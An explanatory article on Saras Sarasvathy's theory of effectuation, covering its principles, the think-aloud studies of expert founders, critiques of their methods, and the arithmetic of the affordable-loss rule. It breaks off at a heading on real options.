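# Effectuation: how expert entrepreneurs shape the future instead of predicting it, and whether an advanced AI could do the same

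## What is effectuation?

Effectuation is a theory of how expert entrepreneurs make decisions when they cannot forecast how a venture will turn out. It holds that they start from what they already have instead of from a fixed goal, stake no more than they can afford to lose, and let the people who commit to the venture help decide what it will become. Saras Sarasvathy introduced the idea in 2001. She received the Global Award for Entrepreneurship Research in 2022, and Foss and colleagues, writing about the award, describe effectuation as one of the key approaches in the field. In *Effectuation* (2024), Sarasvathy counts more than 700 published articles on the subject but adds that most of this work has only looked for signs that people in various settings reason this way.

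### Origins

Sarasvathy founded businesses before she studied them. *How Saras Sarasvathy Rewrote the Rules of Entrepreneurship* (Glinska, 2026) describes her first two ventures in Mumbai: a lunch-delivery service, which she started in the 1980s, and a firm that sold automatic controllers for the water pumps in apartment buildings. The controllers failed badly. The failure left her wondering why schools did not teach what founders otherwise learn by failing, and how the founders who survive make decisions when they cannot know what will happen. She took these questions to Carnegie Mellon University, where Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate and a founder of artificial intelligence, advised her doctoral dissertation. In her research, she recorded expert entrepreneurs thinking aloud as they worked through the decisions of an imaginary start-up, and she developed the theory from those recordings.

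Simon was interested because designers seem to need forecasts of what their designs will do, and he thought forecasting had a dismal record, even for something as simple as population. *Entrepreneurship as a science of the artificial* (Sarasvathy, 2003) quotes him as writing, "If there is any way to design without forecasts, we should seize on it." Sarasvathy came to see the methods of expert entrepreneurs as a way to do this.

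### Causal and effectual reasoning

In *Causation and Effectuation*, the founding article, Sarasvathy (2001) observed that scholars of economics and management usually assume that firms and markets already exist. A manager who sets a price, for instance, can look up the firm's costs and past sales. Someone founding the first firm in a new market has no such figures and no list of options, so advice on choosing the best option is of little help. Sarasvathy argued that scholars need to recognise a second kind of reasoning to explain how firms and markets come to exist.

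She defined the two kinds by what the decision maker takes as given. In causal reasoning, or causation, a person takes a particular effect as given and selects among the means of producing it. In effectual reasoning, or effectuation, a person takes a set of means as given and selects among the effects those means could produce. These means are who the person is (their tastes, traits and abilities), what they know and whom they know. She illustrates the difference with two cooks. One receives a menu, lists the ingredients, shops for them and cooks the dish. The other looks through the cupboards and works out what meal the contents would make.

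Sarasvathy chose the word "effectuation" for this reversal to suggest an inverse of causation. Effectual entrepreneurs still take cause and effect into account, just as the second cook knows as well as the first what heat does to an onion. But the second cook starts without deciding on a dish or estimating how many people will want it. Sarasvathy describes effectual reasoning as closer to design than to choice because the person has to produce the options, and often the goals, before there is anything to choose between.

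### Three kinds of uncertainty

How far a founder can rely on forecasts depends on the kind of uncertainty the founder faces. Sarasvathy draws here on the economist Frank Knight, who reserved "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight also divided risk into odds that people can calculate and odds that they can learn only from records. Sarasvathy pictures each of the three resulting cases as an urn.

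Sarasvathy uses the term "risk" for situations in which a person knows the odds before seeing any results. For example, a fair die has a one in six chance of landing on six, and nobody needs to throw it to find that out. She illustrates risk with an urn that holds fifty green balls and fifty red ones. A person drawing from it knows the chance of each colour but not which colour will come next.

In other situations, people can learn the odds only from experience. An insurer can't work out from first principles how many houses in a town will burn down next year, but with enough records it can estimate the share well enough to set a premium. Knight's other example is the champagne trade, where a fairly steady proportion of bottles burst and the producer treats the loss as an ordinary cost. The matching urn holds an unknown number of balls in an unknown number of colours, and repeated draws gradually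 show the mix. Sarasvathy calls this case simply "uncertainty", which can confuse readers of Knight, who classes a hazard that an insurer can measure as risk.

In other situations, no amount of experience reveals the odds. Parents cannot assign probabilities to the jobs their newborn child might have at forty, because some of those jobs do not exist yet. Sarasvathy's urn now contains random objects of every sort, and even a thousand draws do not help a person guess what else is inside. This is Knightian uncertainty in its strongest sense. The term also covers a milder case, in which people can name the possible outcomes but have no group of similar past cases to calculate the odds from. Knight thought that a great many business hazards were of this type, and that people dealt with them using rough estimates and judgment.

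Some surprises come from facts that the founder does not know but could find out, and testing is the better remedy for these. Sarasvathy's pump controllers burned out equipment in every building that had one, because the design left out a critical step in how the pumps ran. A longer trial on a single pump would probably have exposed the fault, although Glinska presents the episode as a lesson in what entrepreneurs do not know that they do not know. Sarasvathy concedes that expert entrepreneurs may distrust forecasts too much and neglect them where they would work.

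Sarasvathy thinks effectual reasoning belongs in settings with more than just Knightian uncertainty. Founders are often unsure of their goals, too. For example, a person may want to be independent, or to do something with food, without having a target that anyone could plan towards. Founders also often cannot tell which information matters, which she calls isotropy, a term borrowed from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. In her 2003 essay, she also stressed that the environment may depend on the founder. Before anyone has sold a new type of product, there is no settled demand for a researcher to measure, and the founder's own efforts help to form it. She calls such a market endogenous, while an exogenous market exists whatever the founder does. The essay calls the combination of a new product and a new market the "suicide quadrant". Experienced marketers and venture capitalists avoid it, she writes,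 although companies such as General Electric and Apple often emerge there.

### The five principles

Sarasvathy drew five rules of thumb from her recordings. Their names come mostly from sayings and everyday images. She and her colleagues changed the names over the years to try to make the rules easier to teach.

- Bird in hand, from the proverb about two in the bush, means starting with what one already has. Founders take stock of who they are, what they know and whom they know, and ask what they could begin doing at once.
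- Affordable loss means deciding by the downside. A founder settles how much they are able and willing to lose, and invests no more than that, instead of estimating the return and investing in proportion to it.
- Crazy quilt refers to a patchwork made from odd scraps with no set pattern. In plain words, work with whoever is willing to commit something of value, such as money, time or an order, and let those people shape the venture. Partners select themselves by committing.
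- Lemonade is what the saying recommends making when life hands out lemons. Founders treat surprises, including bad ones, as material for the next step.
- Pilot in the plane means that somebody is flying and history does not run on autopilot. People make part of the future by what they do, so founders and their partners concentrate on what they can act on and spend less effort guessing where trends will lead.

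Each rule reduces the need to forecast. A founder who has capped the possible loss can go ahead without a sales estimate, and one who has a signed order doesn't have to guess whether that customer will buy. Sarasvathy goes further and argues that control does not depend on prediction at all.

### One restaurant, two ways

Since 2001 Sarasvathy has explained the contrast with an imaginary Indian restaurant called Curry in a Hurry (Mauer, Smit and York, 2010, *Curry in a Hurry*). The story also appears in the textbook *Effectual Entrepreneurship, Third Edition*.

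In the causal version, the entrepreneur has already decided to open an Indian restaurant and chosen a city. She first researches the local restaurant market to pick a location. She divides potential customers into segments, such as office workers, students and families, estimates the return from each, and selects which to target. Then she designs a restaurant to suit them, raises the money, assembles a team, and carries out a marketing plan while running the restaurant. Each stage relies on earlier forecasts. If she has overestimated what office workers will pay for lunch, the location, menu and loan size are all wrong, and she may learn this only after she has spent the money.

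In the effectual version, she is a good cook who wants her own business but has very little to start it with. She cooks lunch for a few people she knows who work in offices, and their colleagues try it. If they ask for more, she has a small delivery service, and with enough regular customers she may eventually open a restaurant. But she may also find that the office workers enjoy talking with her more than they enjoy her food, and she may end up writing and lecturing for a living. Different first customers might have led her to teach cooking classes or sell packaged meals. Unlike the causal planner, who narrows all possible customers down to a target, she starts with one customer, looks for others like that one, and can say what her market is only after she has built it up.

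Sarasvathy had a very similar experience herself. She too wanted a restaurant she could not afford, so she ran her Mumbai lunch service instead. Glinska reports that instead of advertising, Sarasvathy talked with her customers and asked them to introduce her to colleagues and get her into new offices. The business did well until she hired someone to make the deliveries, and then orders plummeted. Her customers had been paying to talk with her as well as for her food. A survey about dishes and prices would probably have missed this, because she did not yet know to ask about it.

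Sarasvathy uses RealNetworks as a documented example. Its founder, Rob Glaser, set out in 1994 to build an interactive cable television channel with progressive content, and the firm became a leader in streaming audio and video over the web. Sarasvathy argues that a student who took the cable idea through the usual steps of research, forecasts and a business plan would most probably never have arrived at streaming. This is conjecture, and a careful planner who studied the web in 1994 might also have arrived at streaming. Cases like this illustrate the distinction, but they don't show how often founders who start like the cook end up with any business at all.

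### What the theory covers

Effectuation is a theory of entrepreneurial expertise, but it is often misread as a theory of entrepreneurs in general or as a recipe for success. Sarasvathy (2024) corrects this misreading in *Lean Hypotheses and Effectual Commitments*. Her evidence came from experts, and she claims that effectual reasoning reduces what founders lose if they fail and makes any success more likely to be something new. She does not claim that all entrepreneurs reason effectually, that successful ones do, or that a venture will succeed because its founder reasons this way.

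The other misreading equates effectuation with starting from one's means, which is only the first of the five principles. Sarasvathy writes that an action is effectual to the extent that it reduces reliance on predictive information, whether it began from means or from a goal. By this test, a cook who starts with her grandmother's recipes but borrows against a five-year sales forecast is reasoning causally, because she relies on a prediction. A founder with a firm goal who moves ahead only as customers sign orders is reasoning largely effectually. In 2001, Sarasvathy defined effectuation by its given means, but she also tied causation to prediction and effectuation to control. The later article makes reliance on prediction the deciding criterion. A researcher testing the theory who asks founders only whether they began with what they had will therefore misclassify some of them. Perry (2012),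 in a review of the early research, had already listed the difficulty of getting consistent, observable measures from a theory about thinking.

Sarasvathy (2023), in *Questions worth asking for futures worth making*, also rejects the idea that effectuation is the same as bootstrapping (building a firm on very little money), trial and error, or gut feeling. She argues that effectual reasoning is deliberate and open to inspection, because one can ask at any point whether a decision relies on a forecast, and how heavily.

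She thinks good entrepreneurs use both causal and effectual reasoning, favouring effectual reasoning when a venture is young and needing more causal reasoning as the firm grows. In her account, King Gillette mixed the two. He started with a specification, a product that customers would have to buy again and again, and one morning while shaving he thought of a razor with a disposable blade. He then had to develop the blade, find a first market and raise funds, and he revised his plans as he learned from early attempts. Knight's distinctions may explain why the balance should shift with growth. A company with years of orders on its books can use them to forecast next month's sales, much as the insurer can use its records to forecast fires.

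## How do expert entrepreneurs reason when they start a company?

The claim that expert entrepreneurs reason effectually comes from one set of recordings. Starting in 1997, Sarasvathy met 30 founders of companies ranging in size from $200 million to $6.5 billion and recorded them as they worked through the launch of the same imaginary company. The published analyses use 27 of the transcripts.

### Thinking aloud

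Sarasvathy wanted to know what experienced founders have in common when they begin with the same idea and face the same decisions, and how predictable they believe the future is. In her 2008 book on the study, she explains why she did not simply interview them. Entrepreneurs tend to be good storytellers, and a founder looking back on a success can easily describe a tidier decision than the one they made.

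Instead she used protocol analysis, a method that Herbert Simon and his colleagues had developed to study problem solving. A person works on a typical problem from their own field and says whatever comes to mind. The researcher speaks only to prompt someone who has fallen silent. Researchers then transcribe the recording (the transcript is the "protocol"), split it into separate thoughts and count those of particular kinds, such as remarks about cost. Proponents argue that people voice each thought within moments of having it, while it is still in short-term memory, and so have little time to invent a justification. But the method misses thoughts that people don't put into words. Experts in many fields do a lot automatically, so a founder's most practised judgments may go unspoken.

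The imaginary product was a computer game called Venturing, in which the player starts and runs a simulated firm. The founders had to imagine that they had created the game, had a little money of their own and wanted to sell it as a tool for teaching entrepreneurship. Sarasvathy chose a game about entrepreneurship because the founders came from industries as different as steel and biotechnology, and she did not want the product to favour anyone's technical knowledge. The 17-page problem set covered ten decisions that a young company typically faces.

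The first problem gave no market data. The founder had to say who might buy the game, who might compete with it, what they would want to know about both groups, how they would find out, and how far the company could grow. The second problem supplied market research on three groups of customers: 20 million young adults, 30 million older adults who were curious about entrepreneurship, and 200,000 educational institutions. It also gave the sales of rival games, the cost of each way of selling, and survey results on what people would pay. For example, selling through shops would cost at least $500,000 up front, and selling over the internet would cost $20,000. The founder then had to choose the customers, the price and the method of selling.

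The sessions produced 80 hours of tape and 1,500 pages of data, according to Sarasvathy's lecture slides, *The Entrepreneurial Method*. Her main numerical result is that over 63% of the subjects, or about 17 of the 27, used effectual reasoning more than 75% of the time. *Effectual Reasoning in Entrepreneurial Decision Making* reports the same figure. The founders all started the game with the same product but arrived at companies in 18 industries.

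One founder said he would try to sell the game before he had made it: "So my market research would actually be hands on actual selling." Another would have approached a few leading companies and chosen partners among them before spending much capital. A third would have researched what likely customers needed by studying half a dozen products they already used, without a survey or a sales forecast.

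The principles of effectuation came from these transcripts, so the founding study could not also test them. A test required comparing the founders with other people.

### Founders and business students

*Effectual versus predictive logics in entrepreneurial decision-making* (Dew, Read, Sarasvathy and a colleague, 2009) made the first detailed comparison, between the 27 founders and 37 MBA students who had worked through the same two problems.

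Sarasvathy had chosen the founders from two lists: a venture capitalist's selection of the hundred most successful entrepreneurs from 1960 to 1985, and the national winners of Ernst & Young's Entrepreneur of the Year awards. To count as an expert, a person had to have founded at least one company, alone or in a team, stayed with it for more than ten years and taken it public. The 27 founders had each started at least three ventures, and seven on average. The students had some business experience, mostly as managers in large organisations, but 87% had never founded a firm.

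One researcher listed the items to count, starting with four transcripts and adding items from the others until the list stopped changing. An outside coder who did not know the hypotheses then coded every transcript. Agreement between the two sets of codings averaged .82 and was at least .67 for every item. The main counts follow.

| What the coders counted | 27 founders | 37 students |
|---|---|---|
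| Distinct potential markets named | 28 | 12 |
| People who proposed customers outside the three groups supplied | 12 | 2 |
| Remarks about building the venture as a whole | 123 | 5 |
| Mentions of cost or available money | 108 | 27 |
| Partnership opportunities mentioned | 21 | 5 |
| Mentions of gut feeling, intuition or personal opinion | 9 | 6 |
| People who chose to sell directly to customers | 6 | 8 |

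The founders were also more likely than the students to distrust the market research. Dew and colleagues write that 15 founders and 2 students said they did not believe the numbers, but their table of results has 14 founders and 3 students. The discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison. On either count, nearly half of the founders accepted the research, so distrust of forecasts was common among the experts but far from universal.

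The last two rows of the table show no clear difference between founders and students. Even founders who rejected market research hardly ever appealed to instinct, and neither did the students. This supports Sarasvathy's view that effectual reasoning is deliberate. The groups were also equally likely to choose direct sales, at about 22% each. However, three of the six founders who chose direct sales said they would visit customers themselves, while all eight students planned to hire salespeople. Dew and colleagues treat this as further evidence that experts prefer partnerships, though three founders are a small basis for that conclusion.

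*Effectual entrepreneurial expertise* (Sarasvathy, Dew and colleagues, 2007) reported that 89% of the expert founders (24 people) used effectual reasoning more often than causal reasoning, while 81% of the students (30 people) did the opposite. Lester Lave, an economist on Sarasvathy's dissertation committee, wrote in the foreword to her book that all of the founders were "effectuators", but by the 2007 count three were not.

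### What the counts measure

Some of the counts measure the principles only loosely. Dew and colleagues measure affordable loss by counting how often a person mentioned cost or the money available. But a founder can worry about cost without deciding how much they could afford to lose, and careful causal planners worry about cost too. They also treat choosing several customer groups as a sign of pursuing the highest expected return. The students did choose more groups, but someone who sells to three kinds of customer may just as well be hedging against a mistake about one of them.

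Starting from one's means was even harder to measure. Dew and colleagues could count only how often people drew on personal experience, because the task produced too little material on whom they knew or who they were. The founders drew on experience more often, but they had much more of it. They averaged more than 21 years in their own ventures, while the students averaged about six months and most had none.

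The distrust of market research also has more than one possible explanation. The figures came from people who had tried a 15-minute version of the game online and from demonstrations in five bookshops. An experienced founder might doubt that such answers are a good guide to what millions of people will pay, but still rely on a better forecast. The task didn't include a good forecast for comparison, so we can't tell whether the founders distrusted prediction in general or only this research.

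Two features of the analysis may exaggerate the contrast between founders and students. The founders talked more, and Dew and colleagues compared raw numbers of mentions without adjusting for how much each person spoke. Founders mentioned cost more than five times as often per person as students did, and their extra talk could explain part of that gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. Dew and colleagues also gave each person an overall score. The two groups are far apart on a graph of these scores, but the score includes only items on which the groups had already differed significantly, so a wide separation was almost guaranteed.

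The comparison did not test one of the five principles, turning surprises to advantage. Dew and colleagues included no unexpected event because they wanted to keep the sessions to a reasonable length. They could have added one by announcing halfway through, for example, that a school district wanted a different version of the game. They acknowledge the gap and recommend that future research address it.

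### Did experience cause the difference?

Dew and colleagues suggest that founders learn to reason effectually through years of starting companies. The psychologist Robert Baron calls this suggestion reasonable in *Effectual versus predictive logics in entrepreneurial decision making* (2009), a commentary published alongside their paper, but he points out that the researchers tested two groups that were not equivalent to begin with, and tested them only once. A study designed this way can find a difference between the groups but can't establish its cause. The founders may have already distrusted forecasts and looked for partners at 25, before they had started anything, and people with those habits may be more likely to found companies and keep founding them.

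Age is another possible cause. The average founder was born in 1943 and the average student in 1970. The students' ages and birth years imply that they did the task in about 2005, roughly eight years after Sarasvathy began recording founders. The internet changed how people bought software and how firms researched their customers in those years, so even identical questions may have meant something different to the two groups.

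Dew and colleagues concede much of this. They accept that they cannot rule out age as an explanation, that larger samples would make the findings easier to generalise, and that they assumed, without testing it, that the founders had acquired their way of reasoning through experience. They write that a strong claim about experience would need a series of studies of entrepreneurs with different amounts of it. They also suggest that business school explains part of the gap, because it teaches students to research a market, pick a target and plan, which is what the students in the study did. The gap may therefore be due as much to the students' MBA training as to the founders' experience.

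If an MBA strengthens causal reasoning, first-time founders with no business training might have reasoned much more like the experts. Dew and colleagues chose MBA students because they wanted everyone to understand terms such as "market segment" and hoped to identify skills that business schools could teach. The choice suited that purpose, but it left the study without a group of ordinary beginners.

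Baron also writes that several links between the study and the wider research on expert performance remain unclear. That research defines experts as people who perform reliably better than others, usually because of deliberate practice, which is long and effortful work on specific weaknesses. Baron and Henry later argued in *How entrepreneurs acquire the capacity to excel* (2010) that such practice contributes more to outstanding performance than experience or talent does. Founders have fewer chances for this kind of practice than violinists, who can repeat a difficult passage fifty times in an afternoon and hear each mistake. A founder may start seven companies in a lifetime, in different markets, and wait years to learn how each turns out. Dew and colleagues regard the role of deliberate practice in entrepreneurship as an open question.

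### The founders who failed

All 27 founders had taken a company public. Sarasvathy has described them as a representative sample of expert entrepreneurs, and the two lists probably did cover the best-known successes of the period. But the sample includes only people who had a major success, so it can't represent people who start companies in general. All 27 were also men. Dew and colleagues argue that this does not make the sample less representative, because women made up less than half of one percent of those who met the criteria. That supports treating the sample as representative of founders who met the criteria, but it doesn't show whether women who build companies reason the same way.

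Sarasvathy did not record any founders whose careers had ended in failure, which creates survivorship bias, the error of studying only people who succeeded and crediting their success to whatever they share. If most founders whose companies collapsed also named many markets, worried about cost and looked for partners, these habits would be typical of founders and would not explain why some of them became experts. Effectual founders may even fail more often than causal ones, and the experts in the study may be the lucky few who succeeded. The think-aloud data can't show whether either is true.

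Sarasvathy sensibly separates expertise from success. An expert chess player can lose a tournament, and in her view an expert entrepreneur may found several companies that fail while a beginner makes a fortune at the first attempt. So the founders she studied probably had failures behind them, but the sample is still biased because they needed a success to be included. Choosing founders by their record over many ventures, including the failures, would come closer to the reliably superior performance that "expert" implies. The think-aloud study was not designed to test whether ventures run effectually do better.

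### Comparisons with managers

If the students' training or inexperience explained the whole contrast, it should fade when the founders are compared with experienced business people. *Marketing under uncertainty* (Sarasvathy, Read and colleagues, 2009) is not an independent test of this. It compared the 27 founders with 37 managers who had little entrepreneurial expertise, but these were apparently the same 37 people as the MBA students, many of whom had been managers.

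Dew, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Microfoundations for New Market Creation*, gave the Venturing task to a new group of 34 executives and compared their transcripts with those of the original 27 founders. The executives averaged almost 15 years in large organisations, and 85% had never been part of a start-up. The founders came up with 28 distinct new markets and the executives with 19. Fifteen founders talked about partnerships, compared with eight executives. The executives mentioned the size or share of a market more than four times as often per person, and most of them picked a way of selling to fit customers they had already chosen.

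Dew and colleagues also traced the order in which each group tended to work. The executives typically looked for one large market, checked whether they could lead it, and then tried to capture it. If the market seemed too small, they looked for another. The founders more often began with people they could talk to and let the range of possible customers widen from there. Their ideas included selling the game as a gift and adapting it for the military. The executives' ideas, such as corporate training, stayed closer to the materials. Even so, 22 of the 27 founders chose at least one of the three customer groups they had been offered.

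This comparison weakens the idea that the original result only reflected the students' inexperience, but it does not settle what caused the difference. The executives were 41 on average and the founders 55, and a career in a large company may teach people to look for large markets, just as an MBA does. The statistical evidence is also uneven. The difference in the average number of new markets per person had a p-value of .054, just above the usual cut-off of .05, yet the 2018 paper calls it significant. The founders were also the same 27 men, so the paper adds a second comparison group but no new experts.

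*Entrepreneurial expertise and the use of control* (Dew, Read and colleagues, 2015) surveyed new experts. The researchers invited all 1,120 members of two entrepreneur networks and received 412 responses, from which they selected 65 expert entrepreneurs, 63 novices and 78 people with long corporate careers but little start-up experience. Experts needed at least ten years of entrepreneurial experience or more than two ventures, a lower bar than in the founding study. About 28% of the experts' ventures had failed, but people who had given up on entrepreneurship were presumably still rare in the networks.

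Each participant read four short scenarios that differed in how predictable the situation was and how much the person in it could influence events. For example, an engineer with a new head-worn computer device faces an unpredictable market but can do a lot to shape it. An exporter of barbecue sauce to Japan has steady demand but can do little about the government's trade policy. After each scenario, participants rated possible next steps. Some steps relied on prediction, such as forecasting which customers would be most valuable, and others relied on control, such as starting with customers they could reach through existing relationships.

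The researchers then calculated how much more each person favoured control in the two scenarios that allowed it than in the two that did not. They compared each of the first two scenarios with each of the other two and added up the four differences, so someone who answered identically every time would score zero. Expert entrepreneurs averaged 2.81, corporate experts 2.44 and novices 2.19. Most of the variation came from mismatches, in which people favoured control more in a scenario that gave them little of it than in one that allowed it. Novices made larger mismatches, while the two expert groups were similar. The three groups did not differ significantly on the equivalent measure for prediction.

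This finding is more modest and more specific than the one from the transcripts. The expert entrepreneurs were better at reserving control for situations that suited it, but they adjusted their use of forecasts about as well as everyone else. The effect is also small, with a gap between experts and novices of about 0.15 of a point on the rating scale when spread over the four comparisons. The scores measure agreement with the researchers' view of which strategy fits which situation, and nobody ran the ventures to test that view.

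Age cannot fully explain the survey's results, because the corporate experts were slightly older than the expert entrepreneurs and still scored lower on control. The results for people with long experience of both start-ups and large companies are harder to explain. They averaged 2.40, no better than those who had only worked in large companies, yet if starting companies teaches this skill, they should have learned it too. Dew and colleagues speculate that corporate habits, once learned, are hard to set aside. Alternatively, people who go straight into founding companies and never settle into corporate life may think differently from the start. To find out, researchers would have to test people before their first venture and again years later.

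## How does the affordable-loss rule work?

Under the affordable-loss rule, entrepreneurs limit what they could lose instead of estimating what they could earn. The rule is older than effectuation. Dew, Sarasvathy and colleagues (2009), in *Affordable Loss*, trace it to the economist George Shackle, who wrote in 1966 that an entrepreneur can choose the kind and size of a business so that he can afford the most he could lose.

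Sarasvathy found a version of the rule before her dissertation, in a study of bankers and entrepreneurs that she ran with Herbert Simon and Lester Lave. The bankers started from the return they wanted and looked for ways to reduce the risk, while the entrepreneurs started from a level of risk they could accept and looked for ways to raise the return.

### Expected return and affordable loss

The textbook method is to multiply each possible payoff by its probability, add up the results and subtract the cost:

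expected return = sum of (probability × payoff) − cost

The founder goes ahead if the expected return is positive and beats the best other use of their money and time, such as staying in a job. Suppose a new kind of café costs $50,000 to open, has a 30% chance of paying back $200,000 and otherwise pays back nothing. Its expected return is 0.3 × $200,000 − $50,000, or $10,000, so the founder should open it unless they have a better use for their money and time. If the true chance is 20%, the café has an expected loss of $10,000. Someone opening the first café of its kind has no good way to tell whether the chance is 20% or 30%.

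The affordable-loss rule has two conditions, and neither contains a probability or a payoff:

- The worst possible loss is within the founder's limit.
- The project is worth doing even if the founder loses everything they put in.

The two methods therefore need different information. To calculate an expected return, a founder has to estimate future sales and costs, what competitors will do, the odds of each outcome, and what the same money and time would earn elsewhere. To set an affordable loss, they need to know what they own and owe, how much they are willing to lose, how much they could lose in the worst case, and what they would value about the venture apart from profit.

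The choice of rule can change the venture. Dew and colleagues imagine an employee with $250,000 who wants to start a firm. If she estimates that it needs $2 million, she has to raise another $1.75 million before she can begin. If she decides instead that she can afford to lose two years and her $250,000, she designs a firm she can start with that time and money.

The rule also allows ventures with a negative expected return. Dew and colleagues accept this, and think it may help explain why so many people start firms when the average result is poor. Someone who has money to spare and would love to run a bookshop can meet both conditions even if the shop will almost certainly close. That may be a sensible use of spare money, but the rule is a poor way for someone who needs an income to choose a business.

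### Setting the limit

*Toward a theory of affordable loss* (Martina, 2020) divides the decision into two stages, based on interviews about seven ventures in Curaçao. Founders first work out what they are able to put at risk, which determines the projects they could build. They then decide how much of that they are willing to put into a particular project.

What people feel able to risk depends on how they think about their money as well as how much they have. Dew and colleagues draw on the economist Richard Thaler's idea of mental accounting, which is treating money differently according to where it came from or what it is for. Many people would never touch a pension or a child's college fund, but would gamble with a windfall. Earlier research had found that people who inherit money are more likely to start businesses. The usual explanation is that they had been short of cash, but Dew and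 colleagues suggest that an inheritance also feels easier to lose than savings. They proposed, but did not run, an experiment in which one group receives a windfall and another saves the same amount.

Founders also invest time. One of Martina's interviewees, who was developing a mobile payment system, said he was investing only his time. Dew and colleagues argue that people mind losing time less than losing money, because its value is less clear and they can't save it for later. This can lead founders to set their loss limit too high, since working unpaid for two years costs them two years' salary even if the loss feels painless.

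A loss of reputation is even harder to limit, because a founder can't set aside a fixed amount of reputation as they can set aside $20,000. A public failure could make it harder to find customers or investors for the next venture. Dew and colleagues mention reputation only in footnotes, as something else a founder might stake and researchers might study.

A founder's willingness to risk a loss depends partly on loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. In Martina's account, loss aversion may lead founders to stake less where bankruptcy laws are strict, but it can also lead them to stake more. One founder put money into an iPad game partly because he would otherwise have lost much of it in tax.

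Two people with the same savings may have different limits because their circumstances differ. *Social Structure, Reasonable Gain, and Entrepreneurship in Africa* (2016) cites studies from richer countries suggesting that people whose social ties break down feel they could lose less and still get by. It adds that in desperate poverty, this breakdown may also make people want to make their finances more secure.

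Martina's model is best read as a description of how some founders think. He chose people who already used affordable loss and coded the interviews himself, so the study can't show how common the rule is or whether it helps.

Dew and colleagues reduce the rule to four steps for teaching:

1. Work out what you can afford to lose.
2. Decide how much of that to risk on the next step, perhaps half, so that you can try again.
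3. Go ahead only if the step is worth taking even if you lose it all.
4. Keep looking for ways to bring the cash you need closer to zero.

One of Martina's founders took the last step while building a mailbox that would message its owner. He got the wood from an uncle who was a carpenter and made the sensors from two old cables.

### Stopping at the limit

A limit protects founders only if they stop when they reach it. Sarasvathy gives the example of someone who allows herself $5,000 and six months of nights and weekends. Until either runs out, she can keep going without second-guessing herself. After that she seriously considers quitting, which is a weaker commitment than quitting automatically.

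Dew and colleagues speculate that a promise to lose no more than a fixed amount guards against escalation of commitment, in which people put more money into a failing project because they have already put in so much. One of their own examples shows how hard the promise may be to keep. Tom Fatjo, an accountant in Houston, borrowed $7,000 for a garbage truck in 1970 and went on to build a billion-dollar waste company. During one sleepless night early on, he steadied himself by remembering his commitment to succeed "whatever it takes". Dew and colleagues say his decision embodies affordable loss, but a commitment like that has no limit. They recognise that such intensity can end in financial ruin, and recommend a fixed limit to restrain it.

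Loss aversion may also make it harder to stop. Emami Namini and Kapoor found that loss-averse owners were less likely than others to close their firms. The same dislike of losses that leads someone to set a limit may later keep them from accepting a loss.

### One large venture or five small ones

The main financial argument for small stakes is that they allow more attempts. Suppose a founder has $100,000. She could put all of it into one venture with a 20% chance of success, or start five ventures with $20,000 each. The small ones are less well funded, so each has only a 10% chance.

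If the five outcomes are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance of at least one success is about 41%, twice the chance for the large venture. If she starts them one after another and stops at the first success, she will spend about $82,000 on average.

But the same person runs all five ventures, with the same skills and contacts and often in the same economy, so the outcomes are unlikely to be independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that something, such as a recession, makes all five fail, and that otherwise each has a 20% chance of success. Each venture still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 34%. If the chance of a shared disaster is 80% and each venture otherwise has a 50% chance of success, the chance of at least one success falls to 19%, slightly worse than the single large venture. If all five always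 succeed or fail together, it is only 10%.

The size of each success matters too. If the large venture would pay $1 million and each small one $200,000, the average payoff is $200,000 for the large venture and $100,000 for the five small ones combined. The founder who splits her money is more likely to have at least one success, but she would earn less on average.

Some projects cannot be split. For example, a bottling plant might cost $100,000 and have an 80% chance of paying back $200,000. Its expected profit is $60,000, but a founder with a $20,000 limit has to turn it down, because a fifth of the plant would produce nothing. She may be right to do so if losing $100,000 would ruin her, but if she could recover from the loss, she has set her limit too low and missed a sound investment.

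A founder can sometimes restructure a large purchase to limit the possible loss. Richard Branson started Virgin Atlantic with leased aircraft that he could return to Boeing if the airline failed.

### Failed firms and successful founders

Sarasvathy expects founders who follow the rule to lose less when a firm fails, so that they can afford to start another, whether or not the rule also makes failure rarer. She argues that people confuse the success of firms with the success of founders, who may close several firms and still do well over a career. She also writes that about half of new firms soon disappear but that roughly a third of those are profitable when they close, so closing a firm is not always a failure.

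But she goes too far when she writes that founders can "control and create their own success" simply by starting more than one firm. Repeated attempts improve the odds, but in the example of five independent ventures, 59% of founders would still fail at all five.

Sarasvathy, Menon and Kuechle (2011) formalize her argument in *Failing firms and successful entrepreneurs*. They treat each firm as the toss of a biased coin and count a founder as successful after a set number of successful firms. In their example, each firm has a 10% chance of success and the founder needs two successes in at most six attempts. They report that the founder's chance of success is between 34% and 82% higher than a single firm's.

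These figures do not match the example. The chance of at least two successes in six attempts is 11.4%, only 14% higher than the 10% chance for one firm. The formula allows for six failures and two successes, so it describes up to eight firms, for which the chance is 18.7%. The general point still holds, but the benefit depends heavily on how many firms a founder can start and how many have to succeed. A founder who needs only one success in six attempts has a 47% chance.

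Sarasvathy and colleagues then drop the assumption that the outcomes are independent. They argue that one success makes another more likely, because a founder whose firm does well gains money, contacts and a reputation that help the next one. In their simplest model, this can happen only if a failure also makes another failure more likely. They write that the founder's advantage approaches 100% as the link between outcomes becomes perfect, but that figure is only an upper limit. With a perfect link, every later firm has the same outcome as the first. The chance of two successes is then 10%, the same as the chance of one, and starting more firms does not improve the founder's chance of success.

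Starting several firms is much more valuable if people learn from their failures, so that later firms have better odds. Sarasvathy and colleagues believe that people do learn, but leave specific learning effects out of their model. The studies they review had mixed results. One found that founding experience had no significant effect on how firms perform, another found a benefit that rises and then falls with experience, and a third found a benefit for founders who had already succeeded with venture capital. Sarasvathy and colleagues reply that researchers should follow founders over whole careers, because lessons from a failed firm may help only much later. This is reasonable, but it means that studies of single firms cannot confirm their claim. Research on whole careers would also have to account for who chooses to start again. *A Market for Lemons* (2017) raises the possibility of adverse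 selection among serial entrepreneurs, meaning that the less able founders may be the ones who return.

According to *Portfolio Entrepreneurs' Behavior and Performance*, earlier research suggests that people who run several firms at once launch more successful ventures than founders with a single business, although their ventures are less likely to survive. The paper proposes that their main advantage is that they can move staff and money between businesses, so they lose less when they close a new venture. They need not be better at choosing ventures that will succeed. This fits Sarasvathy's emphasis on how much a founder loses if a venture fails, but a founder with only one firm has no other business to move staff to.

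### Real options

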